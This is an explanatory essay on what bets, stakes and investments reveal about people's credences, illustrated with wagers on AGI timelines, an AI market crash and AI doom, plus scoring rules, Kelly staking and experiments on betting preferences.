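# Bets and Investments as Evidence for Forecasts

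## Stakes, odds and probabilities

People who bet on an event, invest in a company or build a data centre lose money if the outcome is unfavourable. Observers often treat this risk as evidence of what those people expect, and then as evidence about the future itself. This inference is common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers bet on milestones, funds invest in AI companies and laboratories order computing equipment years ahead.

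Suppose a researcher bets a colleague that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by the end of 2030. The colleague will pay her $3,000 if it does, and she will pay him $1,000 if it does not. Someone who had thought the chance was 20% reads about the bet and has to decide how much to change that estimate, if at all.

The $1,000 is her stake, which is what a person or firm loses if the event they backed does not happen. Her credence is the probability she privately assigns to the event. If she also published "40% by 2030", that would be a probability forecast, a stated number that others can score once they know the outcome. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so the two parties need one that a third person could apply when the date comes. Users of LessWrong, a discussion site with a culture of betting, use the term "operationalizing"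 for turning a belief into a bet with unambiguous criteria for who has won. A reader who defines AGI differently learns at most what the researcher thinks about the test in the contract.

### The break-even probability

Write S for the stake, W for the net winnings and p for the probability of the event. The bettor gains W with probability p and loses S with probability 1 − p, so her expected gain is

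pW − (1 − p)S.

This is zero or more when p(S + W) is at least S, that is, when

p ≥ S / (S + W).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which the bet has an expected gain of zero. For the bet on AGI, it is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25%. A researcher with a credence of 40% expects to gain $600 (0.4 × $3,000 minus 0.6 × $1,000), and one with a credence of 10% expects to lose $600.

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the two sums, so it is the same for $10 against $30 as for $10 million against $30 million. Longer odds lower it. Someone who risks $1,000 to win $99,000 can expect a profit if the event is more than 1% likely. Accepting a bet therefore puts only a bound on the bettor's credence. If the researcher and her colleague care only about expected dollars, she would accept her side whether she thought the chance of AGI was 26% or 95%, and her colleague would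 accept the other side at any credence below 25%. Their bet shows only that she puts the chance above 25% and her colleague puts it below.

The same rule applies to anything with a price and a fixed prize. A ticket that costs $25 and pays $100 if the event happens puts $25 at risk for a net gain of $75, so the break-even probability is the price divided by the prize. Berkovitz writes in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that an agent will buy the bet only if her degree of belief is at least this ratio.

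### Betting rates as a measure of belief

In the late 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently reversed this rule and used bets to measure belief. According to *The subjective theory*, a chapter on the philosophy of probability, Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death, so de Finetti published first, in 1930. Ramsey considered measuring a belief by the strength of the feeling that goes with it, but rejected the idea because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. He chose instead to measure how far a person is prepared to act on the belief, which a bet expresses in numbers.

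In *The subjective theory*, a psychologist asks a man for his "betting quotient" on some event, a number q between 0 and 1. After he answers, she chooses the prize and decides whether he will buy or sell a ticket at q times that prize. He would quote low if he knew he would be buying and high if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know which, he does best to quote his actual credence. The sum has to be small relative to his wealth, yet large enough to make him think. Ramsey doubted that small bets could do this, given people's "reluctance to bother about trifles". In the bet on AGI, the researcher knew from the start which side she was taking, so the bet yields only a bound on her credence rather than an exact number.

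Ramsey and de Finetti also showed that a person's betting quotients avoid a guaranteed loss if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. Suppose a man quotes 0.6 for rain tomorrow and 0.6 for no rain. Someone can sell him a ticket on each outcome, each with a prize of £1, and he will pay £1.20 and collect £1 whatever the weather. The axioms require only that his quotients be consistent with each other, so he could satisfy them while knowing nothing about the weather.

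In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti treated it as "trivial and obvious" that bets reveal a person's probabilities. He was later less sure, and philosophers still dispute the point. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) argue in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that the offer of a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure.

### From the stake to the event

Anyone who uses the researcher's $1,000 bet to forecast AGI assumes that she took the bet because she thinks AGI is likely enough, and that her opinion is a good guide to what will happen. Either assumption can be wrong even if the other is right.

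De Finetti gave a small demonstration that sincere beliefs can be inaccurate. He had his students write down betting quotients for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter was nearly always the most successful because he knew more about football than anyone else in the room. The students may have reported their beliefs honestly, but they did not know much about football. Similarly, an enthusiast who has seen a few impressive demonstrations may sincerely put AGI by 2030 at 60% and back it with his savings. An onlooker who correctly infers his credence from the bet learns what he believes but hardly anything about AGI.

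Now suppose an investor who follows AI research closely estimates the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10%, and that this is an excellent estimate. Most of her money is in translation agencies, which she expects AGI to ruin. She pays $25 for a contract that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030. By her own estimate the contract is worth $10, so she expects to lose $15 on it. She buys it anyway as a hedge, a position taken to offset a loss elsewhere, just as people buy fire insurance. An onlooker who applies the break-even formula would conclude that a well-informed investor puts the chance of AGI at 25% or more, when her actual estimate is 10%.

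### How far the onlooker should move

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, convert the prior probability to odds and multiply by this ratio. The reader who began at 20% had odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes those odds to 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

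Both links affect this ratio, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60% of specialists already hold a credence above 25% if AGI is coming by 2030, because they have seen signs of it, and that only 30% do if it is not. Suppose also that half of the specialists above 25% accept a bet like the researcher's when offered one, that the rest never do, and that a specialist's decision depends on her credence and on nothing else connected with AGI. The chance that a given specialist takes the bet when offered it is then 30% if AGI is coming and 15% if it is not. The ratio is 2, so seeing her take the bet raises the reader's probability of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 33%.

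If one doubter in five also bets, as a hedge or for fun, the two chances become 38% and 29%, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the reader ends at roughly 25%. More than half of the update is lost because betting is now a less reliable sign of belief. If no doubters bet, but specialists are no better informed than anyone else, so that 60% of them are believers whether or not AGI is coming, the ratio is exactly 1 and the reader should not update at all.

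On hearing of the bet, readers should update their own probability rather than adopt the break-even probability of 25%. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who began at 60% should go up to 75%.

### Scoring probability forecasts

A single bet has one outcome, which is very little evidence of whether somebody's credences track events. A series of probability forecasts gives more. Here, a forecaster assigned probabilities to five events, two of which happened.

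| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | happened (1) | 0.04 |
| B | 80% | happened (1) | 0.04 |
| C | 80% | did not happen (0) | 0.64 |
| D | 10% | did not happen (0) | 0.01 |
| E | 10% | did not happen (0) | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which here is 0.74 / 5 = 0.148. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for someone who is always certain and always wrong.

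Forecasts are well calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Two of this forecaster's three 80% events happened, and neither of her 10% events did. That is about as close as five events permit, since three events cannot happen exactly 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Hers was good, because she gave 80% to both events that happened and to only one of the three that did not.

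Compare a rival who says 40% for all five. Two events in five happened, so his calibration is perfect, and his Brier score is 0.24, a good deal worse than hers. The score can be lower for the less calibrated forecaster because it mixes the two qualities. Group the forecasts by stated probability, and let w be a group's share of all forecasts, p the stated probability, q the frequency with which the group's events happened, and b the frequency over all events. Within a group the average squared gap is

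q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Summing over groups and rearranging, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does step by step, gives

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the calibration error, which statisticians call reliability. The second term, which is subtracted, measures discrimination and is called resolution. The third, b(1 − b), depends only on the events. For the forecaster in the table, the sum is 0.015 − 0.107 + 0.240 = 0.148. Her rival's calibration error and resolution are both zero.

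Discrimination is more valuable to an onlooker than calibration. The forecaster said 80% about both events that happened and one of the three that did not, so in this tiny sample her "80%" has a likelihood ratio of 3. The rival's "40%" has a ratio of 1, because he says it about every event. Given enough of a record, an onlooker can also correct for poor calibration, but cannot get information from a forecaster who always gives the same number. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), the paper by a US Weather Bureau meteorologist that introduced the score, includes a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained only about half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasts were badly overconfident at the top but still useful, because anyone with the table could read "80% or more" as "about half".

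Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, considers a sports market that gives every team a 50% chance in every game. Each game without a draw has one winner and one loser, so teams given 50% win exactly half the time. The market is therefore perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and its Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). A market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game and was wrong in 1% of games would be slightly miscalibrated, but it would score 0.01. If the games really were coin tosses, nobody could improve on 50%, but a bettor would still learn nothing from the market. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) similarly finds that well-calibrated forecasts of financial risk do not necessarily predict well.

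Brier worried that forecasters who knew how their superiors would mark them could state whatever would score best instead of what they thought would happen. A proper scoring rule removes this temptation because a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her credence. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. If her credence is c and she reports r, her expected score is (r − c)² + c(1 − c), which is lowest, and therefore best, when r equals c. With a credence of 70%, she expects 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.30 if she claims certainty. If the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap, she would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a claim of certainty, so she would do better by exaggerating.

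De Finetti also ended up with this kind of measure. Berkovitz recounts that he came to see betting against a bookmaker as a strategic game, in which a bettor may have reason to announce probabilities other than her own. He replaced betting with a variant of the Brier score, in which a person with no opponent to outwit states a probability and receives a penalty that grows with the squared error.

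## What accepting a bet reveals about the bettor's credence

De Finetti's tickets encouraged honesty because people had to name a price before they knew which side they would take. In ordinary bets, people choose their side and haggle over the odds, so their credence is harder to infer.

In 2025 a critic of the AI companies who posts online as Remmelt bet Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if it does not, and Abramovitch pays $25,000 if it does. They defined a crash as at least two of three things happening: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's was below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue dropped below $8.5 billion in any quarter from Q3 2025 to Q4 2026.

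The break-even probability is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%. Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25% and Abramovitch at about 4%, so both expected to make money:

Remmelt: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500

Abramovitch: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800

Their expected gains add up to $6,300, which is the 21-point gap between their credences times the $30,000 they staked in total. Both would have expected a profit at any odds with a break-even probability between 4% and 25%. Someone who knew just the terms of the bet could infer only that Remmelt's credence was above 16.7% and Abramovitch's was below it.

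Remmelt had earlier made a stingier open offer. He would pay $3,125 if there was no crash within the year and collect $25,000 if there was. He called these odds 1:7 and said they implied a 12.5% chance, but the sums he named are 1 to 8 and break even at 11.1%. Some readers thought a general market crash alone was more likely than that, so they concluded that he must be optimistic about AI. But he had published a guess of 40% for that year, without precisely defining a crash, and said he would go lower if a few fixed measures determined whether one had happened. He said he offered poor odds "because I'd want to profit from it."

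At a credence of 40%, the offer was worth $8,125 to him in expectation, and staking less would have made it worth more, as long as someone still accepted. After looking at the forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, he wondered whether he should have offered even less. His credence determined whether he wanted to bet, but he chose the odds by guessing what other people would accept. If a rival pessimist had offered $5,000, he would have had to offer more. Without competition, the odds someone offers can be far from their credence.

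Knowing which bets someone refused would help narrow the range, but people seldom publish the bets they turn down. If Remmelt had accepted odds that break even at 16.7% and turned down odds that break even at 30%, his credence would presumably lie between those two figures.

In a 2026 comment on the bet, Lee Bousfield argued that Remmelt can no longer win, because OpenAI and Anthropic both easily passed their 2025 revenue thresholds and had presumably passed the 2026 ones too. A bad quarter at Nvidia would satisfy only one of the three conditions. The outcome is weak evidence about the two men's judgement, because the absence of a crash had a probability of 96% on Abramovitch's view and 75% on Remmelt's, a likelihood ratio of 1.28. An onlooker who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now favour Abramovitch's by about 56 to 44.

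### What the size of the stake adds

People who are surer of something can be expected to bet more on it, so the size of the stake may contain information that the odds do not. Extracting this information requires an assumption about the bettor's goal. A common one is that she maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, which makes every doubling worth the same to her.

Count her wealth as 1, and suppose she spends a fraction f of it on contracts that cost m each and pay 1 if the event happens. She gets f/m contracts, so she ends up with 1 − f + f/m if the event happens and 1 − f if it does not. With a credence of p, she chooses f to maximise

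p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(1 − m) / (m + f(1 − m)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f),

and solving for p gives

p = m + f(1 − m).

A bettor's credence is the break-even probability plus an amount that grows with the share of her wealth she puts at risk. Gamblers who use the Kelly criterion do this calculation in reverse, working out how much to bet from their credence.

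The researcher who risked $1,000 to win $3,000 on AGI in effect bought contracts at m = 0.25. Her credence was 25.75% if the $1,000 was 1% of her wealth, and 32.5% if it was 10%. An onlooker who knew her wealth, and knew that she bet by this rule, could calculate her credence rather than only a bound on it.

Onlookers rarely know how wealthy or cautious a bettor is. Many people bet less than the rule recommends, because they dislike risk more than it assumes or do not fully trust their own credences. The table gives the credence that a $1,000 bet implies at different levels of wealth and caution.

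| Wealth | Share staked | Follows the rule | Stakes half as much as the rule | Stakes a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 32.5% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| $100,000 | 1% | 25.8% | 26.5% | 28.0% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 25.1% | 25.2% | 25.3% |

The size of the stake adds almost nothing to the evidence about the bettor's credence if she is well off, but it might add a lot if she is not, depending heavily on how cautious she is. A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib, an economics site, similarly observed that you would learn less from a $100 bet by the politician Mitt Romney than from one by a starving PhD student.

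The crash bet is an unusual chance to check the rule, because both men stated their credences. Under the rule, with p = 0.25 and m = 0.167, Remmelt should stake 10% of his wealth, so $5,000 would suit someone with $50,000. Abramovitch was in effect buying a contract on "no crash" at 83.3 cents with a credence of 96%, so he should have staked 76% of his wealth. If he was worth $500,000, his $25,000 stake would imply a 15.8% chance of a crash, about four times his stated figure. But he couldn't have bet more at those odds unless Remmelt had been willing to raise his own stake, so the $25,000 may reflect Remmelt's limit rather than Abramovitch's confidence.

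### Single bets and whole portfolios

Economists argued on their blogs in 2012 and 2013 about whether bets show belief. The argument began when Nate Silver, an election forecaster at the *New York Times*, offered to bet on his presidential forecast and the paper's public editor objected. Tabarrok (2012), in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, replied that the paper should make its pundits bet. He suggested, in a passage quoted in Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, that the paper hold back part of Silver's salary and bet it at the odds his model implied. The paper would choose Silver's side of the bet at random and tell him which side it was only after the election.

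Tabarrok's scheme resembles de Finetti's tickets but gives a weaker incentive. Suppose Silver's credence is c and he publishes r. On a contract that pays $1, he expects to gain c − r if the paper buys for him and r − c if it sells. These average to zero for any r, so a forecaster who cared only about expected dollars could publish anything. But r does affect how widely his winnings vary. The average squared gain or loss is c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r², which is the expected Brier score and is lowest when r = c. The scheme therefore works only on people who dislike risk, which probably includes most people with a salary.

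Noah Smith, another economics blogger, objected in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* that it is a mistake to look at one asset or bet separately from everything else a person owns. He used two of his own bets as an example. DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, printed the terms of the first. DeLong would owe Smith a pizza dinner, plus 49 times its cost in cash, if core inflation passed 5% over any 12 months in a three-year period while unemployment averaged at least 6%. This gave Smith odds of 50 to 1 on high inflation. Smith then gave the financial commentator Patrick Chovanec odds of 25 to 1 on the same thing.

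*Betting odds* (2015) works through the two bets with equal stakes. Say each is $10. With inflation above 5%, Smith collects $500 from DeLong and pays Chovanec $250. With inflation below 5%, he pays DeLong $10 and collects $10 from Chovanec. He gains $250 or breaks even, so the pair is worth having at any credence above zero. An onlooker who knew only about the bet with DeLong would conclude that Smith put the chance of high inflation above 2%, and one who knew only about the bet with Chovanec would conclude that he put it below 3.8%. Neither inference is sound. (The hedge was complete only if Chovanec's bet had the same condition on unemployment. Otherwise high inflation with low unemployment would have cost Smith both bets.)

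Tabarrok conceded the example in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), but thought it unusual. Many bets create an asset that exists nowhere else, so nobody can cancel them out. He had bet Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, on how a certain expert would answer a question, and no market trades contracts on that. This is a good answer to Smith's trick, because the trick requires a second bet on nearly the same event. But a hedge need not be exact, and a person can also use a bet to hedge a career or a business.

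To see how much this matters, let k be what a dollar is worth to the bettor if the event happens, relative to what it is worth if it does not. With stake S and winnings W, she accepts when pkW is at least (1 − p)S, that is, when

p ≥ S / (S + kW).

With k = 1 this is the ordinary break-even probability. Suppose that the researcher's wealth would fall by half if AGI arrived, because her savings are in the wrong companies. If she values money logarithmically, a dollar is worth twice as much to her with AGI as without it, and she will take the bet on AGI at any credence above 1,000 / 7,000, or 14.3%, instead of 25%. A small stake does not remove this effect, because k depends almost entirely on her circumstances in each outcome rather than on the bet. The investor with the translation agencies, who paid $25 for a $100 contract that she thought had a 10% chance of paying, must have valued a dollar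 after AGI at least three times as highly as a dollar without it.

Smith and Tyler Cowen proposed looking at a person's whole portfolio. Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, had asked in an earlier exchange that Caplan discussed on Econlib how scholars would feel about having to publish their investments, since "Those portfolios are their real bets." Tabarrok objected that a portfolio could express all of a person's beliefs only if trading cost nothing and there was an asset for every possible state of the world. Caplan argued in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that if portfolios reveal beliefs, Smith and Cowen should be able to tell what a stranger believes from his holdings, and they can't do so even for his financial beliefs. He added that most people hardly ever touch their investments, and that Cowen changes his mind a hundred times a day but has followed one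 simple financial strategy for years. Cowen answered that he adjusts his spending and his use of time instead, and that anyone who wants to know what a person really thinks should look at those and at whom the person married. Such choices may well show what someone values, but it is hard to see how anybody would get a probability of AGI by 2030 from them.

Caplan's positive case relies on mental accounting, people's habit of keeping their money in separate compartments. He argues that someone who bets on inflation thinks about inflation and ignores how the bet fits with their pension. If this is right, k is close to 1 in practice and the ordinary break-even formula works for ordinary people, though not for professional investors or for Smith. But Caplan supports the claim only with observations about how people manage their portfolios, not how they bet.

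Cowen used the same inertia against him. If people rarely adjust their portfolios, then a wide range of portfolios must seem about equally good to them, and a small bet leaves them within that range. They can therefore bet to express an attitude, as they would cheer for a basketball team. He also noted that Caplan is known for a theory of "rational irrationality", which says that people think more carefully when more of their own money depends on the answer. By that theory, a $100 bet should discipline belief rather weakly. The point is fair when comparing small bets with large ones, but weak when comparing them with talk, which risks no money. Tabarrok maintained that even small bets change what people say and make them define their claims precisely. In the crash bet, for example, Remmelt started with a 40% guess about something he could not define, and was at 25% by the time he had a contract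 with three numerical thresholds.

In *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), Caplan disputed Cowen's suggestion that people who trust their forecasts should buy shares. Suppose Caplan expects US unemployment to fall to 4% within a year. Share prices may already reflect that fall, in which case he has no reason to buy, even if he is right and his opponent is wrong. He could still bet against his opponent on the unemployment rate. This seems correct as an argument about credence, because a share price depends on too many things for a purchase to show what the buyer thinks about any one of them.

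In the same post, Caplan expected his betting record to reach 22 wins out of 22 within two weeks. One reader objected that he generally bets on the status quo at even odds. If so, accepting each bet showed only that his credence was above 50%. But if the bets were independent, somebody with a 50% chance of winning each one would win all 22 only about once in four million attempts. To have an even chance of winning them all, he would need about a 97% chance on each. Caplan was probably accepting bets that he was nearly certain to win, and nobody could have told this from the terms of any one of them.

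Caplan says a normal person who won't bet on a claim is being "shifty as a weasel", but Eli Dourado's *Some points on betting* is more sympathetic. He writes that people already have far too much at stake in their own success, and betting on their own opinions adds to that risk, so a sincere person may have good reason to decline. He still thinks the expected winnings should often outweigh these drawbacks, which means a refusal is still informative. That is plausible for large bets, but not for small ones. A researcher with a credence of 40% who could risk $100 to win $300 expects to gain $60, and the time she spends drafting the terms could easily be worth that much. One commenter on Caplan's post noted that someone who has already invested heavily on the assumption of high inflation may sensibly decline to add to the position. An essay on Econlib compares the demand to bet with boys daring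 another boy to pull a girl's ponytail, where the boy may refuse out of fear or politeness.

Dourado also makes the best case for combining the two approaches. A bet is a new asset that the bettor could not easily have assembled from existing ones, so it lets them express more through their portfolio. An onlooker who knows about the bettor's job and savings can roughly estimate k and correct for it, while one who knows only about the bet has to guess.

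### When the outcome changes what money is worth

Wealth is only one reason for k to differ from 1. Philosophers and economists call it state-dependent utility when a dollar is worth more or less to a person depending on which event occurs. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) begins with an expert on the politics of a remote country who believes a certain candidate will win. She considers his victory such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. Her k is zero, so no odds will persuade her to bet on him, and a foreigner who studies her bets will conclude that the candidate has no chance.

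Baccelli's main case has a long history in decision theory. A surgeon's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. In most of the variations he thinks that they are even. What his bets show depends on how he would react to her death:

- If he would enjoy everything half as much, then k is 1/2 for bets on her death. He will pay no more than 33 cents for a contract that pays $1 if she dies, and up to 67 cents for one that pays $1 if she lives. An onlooker who ignored k would say that he gives her a two-in-three chance.
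- If he would stop caring about money altogether, he will pay nothing for a contract on her death, as though he thought it impossible.
- If he would renounce the world and regard money as a burden, he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.
- If he would become more cautious about money, his bets contradict one another. Suppose that $x is worth x to him if she lives and only √x if she dies. Offered a $100 prize, he prefers to bet on something that can happen only if she lives and that he thinks has a 10% chance, rather than on her death, which he puts at 50% (0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10). With a $9 prize he prefers to bet on her death (0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3).

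An onlooker can at least tell from the contradictory bets that something is wrong. The husband who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died is harder to detect, because his bets are consistent. They are identical to those of a man who has 67% credence in her survival and values money equally whether or not she survives. Bets reveal only the product of credence and the value of money, and any number of combinations of the two give the same product.

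In Tsakas's *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), a woman whose husband is paralysed is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If she values money equally in both cases, she puts his chance of staying paralysed at 10%. If she values it twice as much when he is well and can enjoy it with her, the same indifference implies 18%, and if she values it three times as much, 25%.

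One remedy is to ask people what money would be worth to them. In the version Baccelli examines, the surgeon compares prospects such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" with others in which it has failed, each with stated probabilities. k can be calculated from these comparisons, and his credence can then be inferred from his ordinary bets. But nobody could offer him some of these choices, because he would have to choose between holding one belief and holding another. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices. That is awkward for anyone who trusts bets because they distrust what people say, since interpreting a bet would then depend on the answer to a hypothetical question.

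Tsakas's own remedy avoids hypothetical questions by having the person bet on something else. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial that gives half its patients the drug and half a placebo, and his wife, who does not know which he got, bets on it. One bet is cancelled unless he recovers, and another is cancelled unless he stays paralysed. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she has no reason to care which pill he took, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way and k drops out of each bet.

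Her credence in his recovery then follows. Suppose, for example, that her bets imply a 60% chance that he got the drug if he recovers and a 20% chance if he does not. Let r be her credence that he recovers. The overall chance that he got the drug must be one half, so 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, which makes r 75%. By the same reasoning, she must put his chance of recovery at 60% on the placebo and 90% on the drug. The 60% is her credence that he would recover without the trial, which the observer wanted to know, and her bets reveal it even though she never bet on his recovery.

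This works only if the substitute is related to the event and doesn't matter to the bettor in any other way. A drug with unpleasant side effects would not work. For AGI, the substitute would have to be a fact that goes along with early AGI but that the bettor does not care about once she knows whether AGI has come. Such facts are not easy to find. The argument is also purely theoretical, and public bets do not take this form.

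A bet is also harder to interpret when the bettor can influence the event. Baccelli gives the example of an archer who wins $100 if he misses the target. He may take the bet because he intends to miss, in which case we can't infer anything about his skill from it. A similar problem arises when a researcher bets on a milestone that her own team is working towards.

### Lending against the end of the world

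For a bet on human extinction, k is zero for everyone, because nobody would be left to spend the winnings. The optimist can get round this by paying the pessimist first. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. If there are still people on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030, Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan made a similar bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

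Financially this is a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. Let d be Colburn's credence that it will, r the yearly interest rate (after inflation) at which he values money now over money later, and T the length of the loan in years. He breaks even when $250 equals (1 − d) × $500 / (1 + r)^T, that is, when

d = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

If he is indifferent between a dollar now and a dollar in 2030, the break-even probability is 50%. That probability falls quickly as the discount rate rises. Caplan made the bet in the first half of 2026, so the loan lasts about 3.6 to 4 years.

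| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom, 3.6 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 40% | 39% |
| 10% | 30% | 27% |
| 20% | 4% | below zero |

The last row uses a rate of 20%, which somebody might pay on a credit card, and its result depends on the exact date of the bet. Doubling $250 works out at 19% a year over four years and 21% over 3.6 years, so at four years the bet would be a good loan even for a borrower who was certain that the world would survive. If Colburn could otherwise borrow only at such rates, his acceptance is no evidence of what he believes about AI. If he has savings that earn a few per cent, it suggests a credence of about 40% or more, unless he accepted for fun or to make a public point.

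The same calculation shows that the 2017 bet is much weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's credence than it seems. Caplan reckoned he was doubling his money over 12 years, or about 6% a year. At a real rate of 5%, Yudkowsky would have expected to come out ahead with any credence in doom above 10%. Colburn accepted the same doubling over less than a third of the time, so at the same 5% rate he needs a credence about four times as high.

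Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that they obviously would borrow if they took their view seriously. By the formula, a borrower with a 30% credence in doom within four years expects to repay less than he borrowed only if the interest is below about 9% a year. Above that rate, he shouldn't borrow even if he doesn't mind the 70% chance of facing the debt in 2030. The lack of massive borrowing is therefore good evidence against anyone who claims to be 90% sure of doom by 2030, but poor evidence against someone who says 30%.

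### Betting on what one knows

Psychologists have tested whether people's willingness to bet follows their credence by asking them for both. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, gave 55 students 30 multiple-choice questions on topics such as history and sport, and asked how confident they were of each answer, from 25% (a pure guess among four options) to 100%. For half of the questions, the students could then bet on their answer or enter a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. For example, a student who was 75% confident could bet on being right or draw from a bag of 100 chips in which 75 were winners. If only probability mattered, the student would have had no reason to prefer either option.

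In an experiment by Heath and Tversky, students preferred to bet on a lottery when unsure and on their own answer when confident. The 26 students who played for money chose their own answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or less, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or more. Among those who took part for course credit, the figures were 22% and 69%. When Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with a lottery that was 6% more likely to win, students who were 75% confident still chose their own answer 70% of the time. The students were also overconfident. The paid group got 47% of the questions right but had an average confidence of 60%.

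Heath and Tversky's explanation is that a bet brings credit or blame as well as money. Somebody who knows football can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset, while somebody who knows nothing about it gets little credit for winning and looks ignorant after losing. People would therefore like betting on subjects they know, whatever the probability of winning. An experiment on long shots, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture, supports this. When the 108 students thought their guess was probably wrong but felt they knew the field, they preferred betting on it to a matching lottery in 61% of cases, compared with 36% when they felt ignorant.

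In another experiment, Heath and Tversky estimated that this preference cost participants 15% of their expected earnings. They recruited 12 students who knew politics but not football and 11 who knew football but not politics. The students predicted 40 events and then ranked sets of three bets with equal stated probabilities: one in their strong field, one in their weak field and one on chance. They mostly ranked the strong-field bet first. Because they were most overconfident in that field, those bets would have won 60% of the time, compared with 64% for weak-field bets and 69% for chance bets.

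The last experiment shows that an onlooker who infers credences from prices can underestimate them when the bettor doesn't know the subject well. Sixty-eight students said how much bets with a $15 prize were worth to them. Some bets were on familiar matters, such as whether New York is more than 2,500 miles from San Francisco by air, and others on unfamiliar ones, such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. Different students priced each statement and its opposite. The average price was $7.12 for familiar bets and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones, a premium of nearly 20% for familiarity. If the onlooker divides prices by the prize to get probabilities, those of a statement and its opposite add up to 95% for familiar bets and 79% for unfamiliar ones, instead of 100%. A coin toss with the same prize was worth $7, so most of the gap came from a discount on unfamiliar bets. If the same discount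 applied to bets on AGI, somebody outside the field would need a credence of about 29% to accept a bet that breaks even at 25%.

Later work supports the effect but limits where it applies. In three experiments, Moore and co-authors (2010) separated the feeling of competence from the dislike of unclear odds, which earlier tests had mixed together, and found that each had its own effect. *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) found that the dislike of unclear odds seemed to disappear when people considered a bet on its own. It appeared when they could compare the bet with a clearer one, or themselves with somebody better informed. A layman makes the second comparison when an AI researcher challenges him to a bet.

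The students in the quiz won $1.50 or nothing, so they couldn't lose money. Real bettors can, and many people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. If the researcher minds losses twice as much, losing her $1,000 stake weighs as much as a $2,000 gain, and she needs a credence of 2,000 / 5,000, or 40%, before she accepts a bet that breaks even at 25%. Her acceptance would therefore show that her credence is at least 40%, while her refusal would show only that it is below 40%, not that it is below 25%. If she sincerely held a credence of 35%, she would still turn down the bet, even though she expected to make $400 on it.

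## What a public bet tells an audience

People who bet on AI usually announce it, and they know when they agree to the terms that the announcement can bring them readers, interviews and a reputation for courage. A researcher may therefore accept a bet in public that she would have refused in private, and anyone who applies the break-even formula to it will overestimate how likely she thinks she is to win.

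### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it proves false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that listeners can still learn from such statements, but only as far as the speaker's interests match theirs. Suppose a commentator wants readers to put the chance of AGI ten percentage points higher than he does, and they know this. They will mark down any number he names, so he has a reason to inflate it, and they can't rely on his exact numbers. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, readers start out thinking that his credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. He can then credibly tell them only whether it is below or above 30%. If he says "unlikely" for the lower range and "likely" for the higher one, readers will assume 15% and 65% on average. With a credence of exactly 30%, he wants them to believe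 40%, halfway between the two, so he is indifferent between the words. He prefers "unlikely" at any lower credence and "likely" at any higher one. If he wanted readers' estimates to be 25 points or more above his own, they could learn nothing from him.

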